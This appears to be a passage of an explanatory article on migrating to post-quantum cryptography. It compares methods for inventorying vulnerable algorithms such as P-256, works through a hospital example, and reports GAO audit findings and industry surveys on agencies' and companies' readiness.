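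Other uses of cryptography are harder to see. A phone checks the signature on its operating system with a key built into the hardware. A bank keeps its most valuable keys in hardware security modules, sealed devices that sign data on request and never release the keys. The supplier of a lift, a scanner or a payroll service may not know what cryptography it contains, because the supplier bought the parts from someone else. Many organisations also have certificates that an engineer made by hand years ago to connect two servers, with an expiry date far in the future so that nobody would have to renew them.

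Old cryptography is also hard to find because the same algorithm or curve can have several names. The elliptic curve P-256 is also called secp256r1 and prime256v1, depending on who wrote the standard or the software, so a search for one name misses the others.

American agencies have been asking for such inventories for years. In 2023, CISA, the NSA and NIST told organisations to involve their suppliers and look for cryptography that quantum computers could break, including in the signatures on software and firmware updates, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA, NIST factsheet addresses migration to post-quantum cryptography*. The R Street Institute criticises any agency that needed the NSA's December 2026 reminder for having put off basic modernisation and ignored both the June order and OMB's memorandum.

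### What each search method finds and misses

OMB considers manual searches inadequate at this scale and recommends several kinds of automated tools. Certificate records are another useful source, though OMB does not list them.

| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network scan | Algorithms that a server accepts when the scanner connects to it | Services behind firewalls or on unusual ports, users' own certificates, and anything that happens offline |
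| Code analysis | Calls to cryptographic functions in a program | Suppliers' products without source code, and algorithms chosen in a settings file |
| Software bill of materials | Names and versions of the libraries in a product | Which of a library's algorithms the product uses, and code that somebody copied by hand |
| Certificate records | Keys in certificates from public authorities or the organisation's own | Key exchange, handmade certificates, and keys that have no certificate |
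| Cryptographic bill of materials | Results of the other methods and suppliers' answers, in one list | Whatever the other methods and the suppliers missed |

A network scan is the easiest place to start. Cloudflare Radar has a free one that reports whether a single website's server supports post-quantum key exchange. It checks port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic, unless the user names another. Scans in general can miss forgotten services, which often run on ports nobody thought to check. A scan also shows only how the server responded to the scanner, and the same server may routinely use P-256 with old clients.

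Code analysis conflicts with another piece of OMB's advice. OMB wants programs to read the choice of algorithm from a settings file instead of having it built in, so that an administrator can change the algorithm without new software. The code of such a program doesn't show which algorithm it uses, so the inventory has to include the settings on every machine, and these can change after the search.

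A software bill of materials lists the components in a product. It might show that a product contains OpenSSL 3.5, a very common library that supports RSA, P-256, ML-KEM and dozens of other algorithms. That entry shows only which algorithms the product could use. A cryptographic bill of materials is meant to record the algorithms themselves, but the supplier has to be able and willing to fill it in.

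None of these tools covers past use of cryptography, and replacing keys does not protect encrypted data that has already been stolen. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, told gHale that companies should also list the algorithms they used in the past and ask whether an earlier intruder took encrypted data that could now be at risk.

### Tracing P-256 through a hospital

Suppose a hospital hears that P-256 may be weak and wants to find everywhere it uses the curve. It starts with three systems: the website where patients read their test results, the VPN staff use to reach patient records from home, and its infusion pumps.

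An outside scan of a hospital's website can miss old cryptography behind it. The scan shows that browsers connect using X25519MLKEM768, a hybrid post-quantum key exchange, and that the site's certificate has a P-256 key. But the hospital pays a company like Cloudflare to handle visitors, and that company's connection to the hospital's own server still uses P-256 for key exchange. The outside scan can't reach that server because the firewall admits only the company's traffic, so somebody has to scan from inside or read the logs.

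No scan will show the third use, because it is inside the encrypted connection. When a patient logs in, the website issues a token, a short signed text that identifies the patient to the hospital's other programs. The signature uses P-256, under the name ES256. If the hospital wrote the program, it can find this use by searching the source code for "ES256", but if a supplier wrote it, the hospital has to ask the supplier.

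A scanner that connects to a hospital's VPN gateway detects P-256 in the key exchange. It can't detect the certificates on the laptops, each with its own P-256 key, because the laptops send them only after encryption has begun. The certificates come from the hospital's private certificate authority, so they aren't in public certificate logs, but the hospital can look for them in the authority's database. Many of the keys are in security chips that support only P-256 and RSA-2048, which limits what the hospital can switch to without buying new laptops.

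A hospital's infusion pump checks its firmware at every start-up, using a public key that the manufacturer built into a chip, and the check doesn't use the network. The hospital has no source code, and the pump's bill of materials lists the start-up program but not its signature algorithm. Only the manufacturer knows that the pump uses P-256, and if the key is fixed in the chip, even the manufacturer can't change it without replacing hardware.

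The hospital has found six uses of one curve by five routes, and those uses need different treatment. The VPN and the inner website connection carry medical records, which need to stay secret for years, so those two connections come first. If the software supports a hybrid, turning it on is a small job. The login tokens are nearly as easy, because the hospital controls the programs that sign and check them, and each token expires within hours. The site's certificate will probably change at its next renewal. The laptops can wait for a planned replacement or move to RSA-2048 as a stopgap.

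The hospital can put the pumps on a separate network where they accept updates from a single computer, and have a technician check each update against a fingerprint that the manufacturer supplies through another channel. This would stop a forged update that arrives over the network, but not one that somebody installs by hand. Beyond these measures, the hospital has to wait for a new model.

### What audits and surveys have found

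Federal agencies have had to keep inventories of vulnerable cryptography since 2022, so their record is a fair test of how hard the work is. An October audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found none of 24 agencies fully prepared. The GAO checked whether each agency kept its inventory up to date, had identified the money for migration and had tested the new algorithms. Alder (2026) reports in *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* that only one agency fully met any of these criteria.

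Most of the inventories left out some of the agency's high-impact systems or high-value assets, which agencies are supposed to migrate first. Others lacked basic facts such as the operating system. Officials at one department, which the auditors did not name, said its unclassified systems alone support more than 4 million endpoints (physical or virtual devices). At one endpoint a minute, a person working full-time would need about 33 years to check them all once.

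GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) attributes the gaps partly to a lack of people who understand cryptography and partly to missing procedures for building inventories, finding money and planning tests. It made 89 recommendations to 23 agencies. Twelve agencies agreed, two agreed in part, and one disagreed with three of its four recommendations. Seven took no position, and Alder adds that the Department of the Interior did not respond.

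The audit covers February 2024 to September 2025, and GAO then spent a year preparing a version it could publish, so the findings are older than the publication date suggests. OMB has since issued new instructions, and ONCD told the auditors that it had always expected the inventories to improve with each annual round. But OMB wrote in June 2026 that agencies had "already identified" the older systems that would be too hard or costly to migrate. If most inventories were missing priority systems nine months earlier, agencies have probably missed some of these older systems too.

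Incomplete inventories also make the cost uncertain. In July 2024 the White House estimated that migrating the government's priority systems would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035, not counting national security systems. That estimate relies on the agencies' own inventories and cost estimates, both of which GAO found inadequate, and assumes that spending could continue until 2035. Because it leaves out systems the agencies haven't listed, the true cost is more likely to be higher than lower.

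Evidence about private companies is thinner. ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security staff, polled more than 2,600 people in such jobs in 2025, and only 5 per cent said that their organisation had a defined strategy for quantum computing. ISACA sells training in the field, and people choose whether to answer its polls, but even if the true share were several times higher, most organisations would still lack a strategy.

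After the December warning, Shachar Hirshberg, chief executive of the security company Artemis, told gHale that 95 per cent of the certificates it sees across its customers use RSA-2048 and that none are post-quantum. This is a vendor's count of its own customers' certificates, with no sample size, so it can't represent companies in general, least of all on the public web, where P-256 is more common. Hirshberg presented the figure as a reason for alarm, but the NSA tolerates RSA-2048 in some older systems while telling operators to look for P-256. If the figure is even roughly typical of what companies run internally, many of them may have less to replace urgently than companies that modernised by adopting elliptic curves for their certificates.

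### Moving too fast and too slowly

The R Street Institute worries about how people will read the NSA's word "immediate". It wants organisations to start now, with funding and their leaders' attention, but thinks that trying to finish at once would almost guarantee outages. Otto quotes similar advice from Richard Horne of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who suggests two modest steps for now: adopting the centre's recommended TLS settings and finding out what cloud providers plan to do.

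Most of the danger comes from removing old algorithms. Suppose 4,000 people use the hospital's VPN and 3 per cent of them have software too old for the hybrid. If the hospital adds the hybrid and keeps P-256 as a fallback, 3,880 people get better protection and the other 120 can connect as before. If it removes P-256 the same night, those 120 can't log in, and one of them may be the radiologist on call. The hospital could have identified them beforehand from two weeks of logs. Cloudflare began offering its customers this kind of record in September (*Is your domain using post-quantum encryption?*, 2026).

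Adding an algorithm is also risky, as Chrome's trouble with two-packet messages showed. No test laboratory contains every old firewall in a real network, which may be why the officials and executives in MeriTalk's *Federal Post-Quantum Readiness Starts With Visibility, Experts Say* (2026) want agencies to test changes in production. A careful team would switch on the hybrid for 1 per cent of connections, watch for failures, and be ready to switch it off.

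Organisations have little reason to delay changing key exchange, because most of the benefit comes from the safer change and somebody may be recording their traffic while they wait. Signatures are harder to judge because the benefit comes from the change that causes outages. If breaking a key really costs anything like the rumoured $100 million, nobody will attack one hospital's VPN, and the hospital would be foolish to lock out its staff next week to prevent it. The pump manufacturer should be in much more of a hurry than its customers, because an attacker who broke its signing key could put forged firmware on every pump of that model in every hospital. The hospital's most useful contribution may be to press the manufacturer to move faster.

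Valsorda, who takes the threat to 256-bit curves more seriously than most, follows roughly this order. He is moving key exchange to hybrids as soon as possible, but for authentication he is only preparing to require ML-DSA or, failing that, RSA-3072 or P-384. He advises organisations to move their private certificate authorities to ML-DSA now, which they can do without waiting for browser makers because they control the devices that check the certificates. He is planning for attacks on elliptic curves or RSA to improve within weeks or months. He concedes that ordinary bugs that let an intruder run programs on a server might matter more than any of this. A security team that stops patching to look for P-256 could make its organisation less safe.

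Keenan Skelly, chief executive of Divergent Labs, told gHale that the goal hadn't changed, only the pace. She singled out equipment whose cryptography was fixed at the factory, down to "the badge reader at the front door", because most organisations haven't budgeted for replacing it. She also said on December 3 that nothing protecting today's networks had been cracked, but this was less reassuring two days later, when the labs confirmed their findings. She advised organisations to ask every vendor in writing for its post-quantum plans and to treat the lack of a plan as an answer, which is sound advice with or without those findings.

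Even Cloudflare, which employs specialists in post-quantum cryptography and has worked on it for almost a decade, needs until some time in 2027 to finish its migration. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, which sells tools for this work, told Otto that the migration would be hardest for critical infrastructure and other organisations without the money or staff to keep up. A small water company with two IT employees can install updates, ask its suppliers questions and write better terms into its next contract, but it can't replace its pumps and valves until manufacturers sell better ones and it can afford them.
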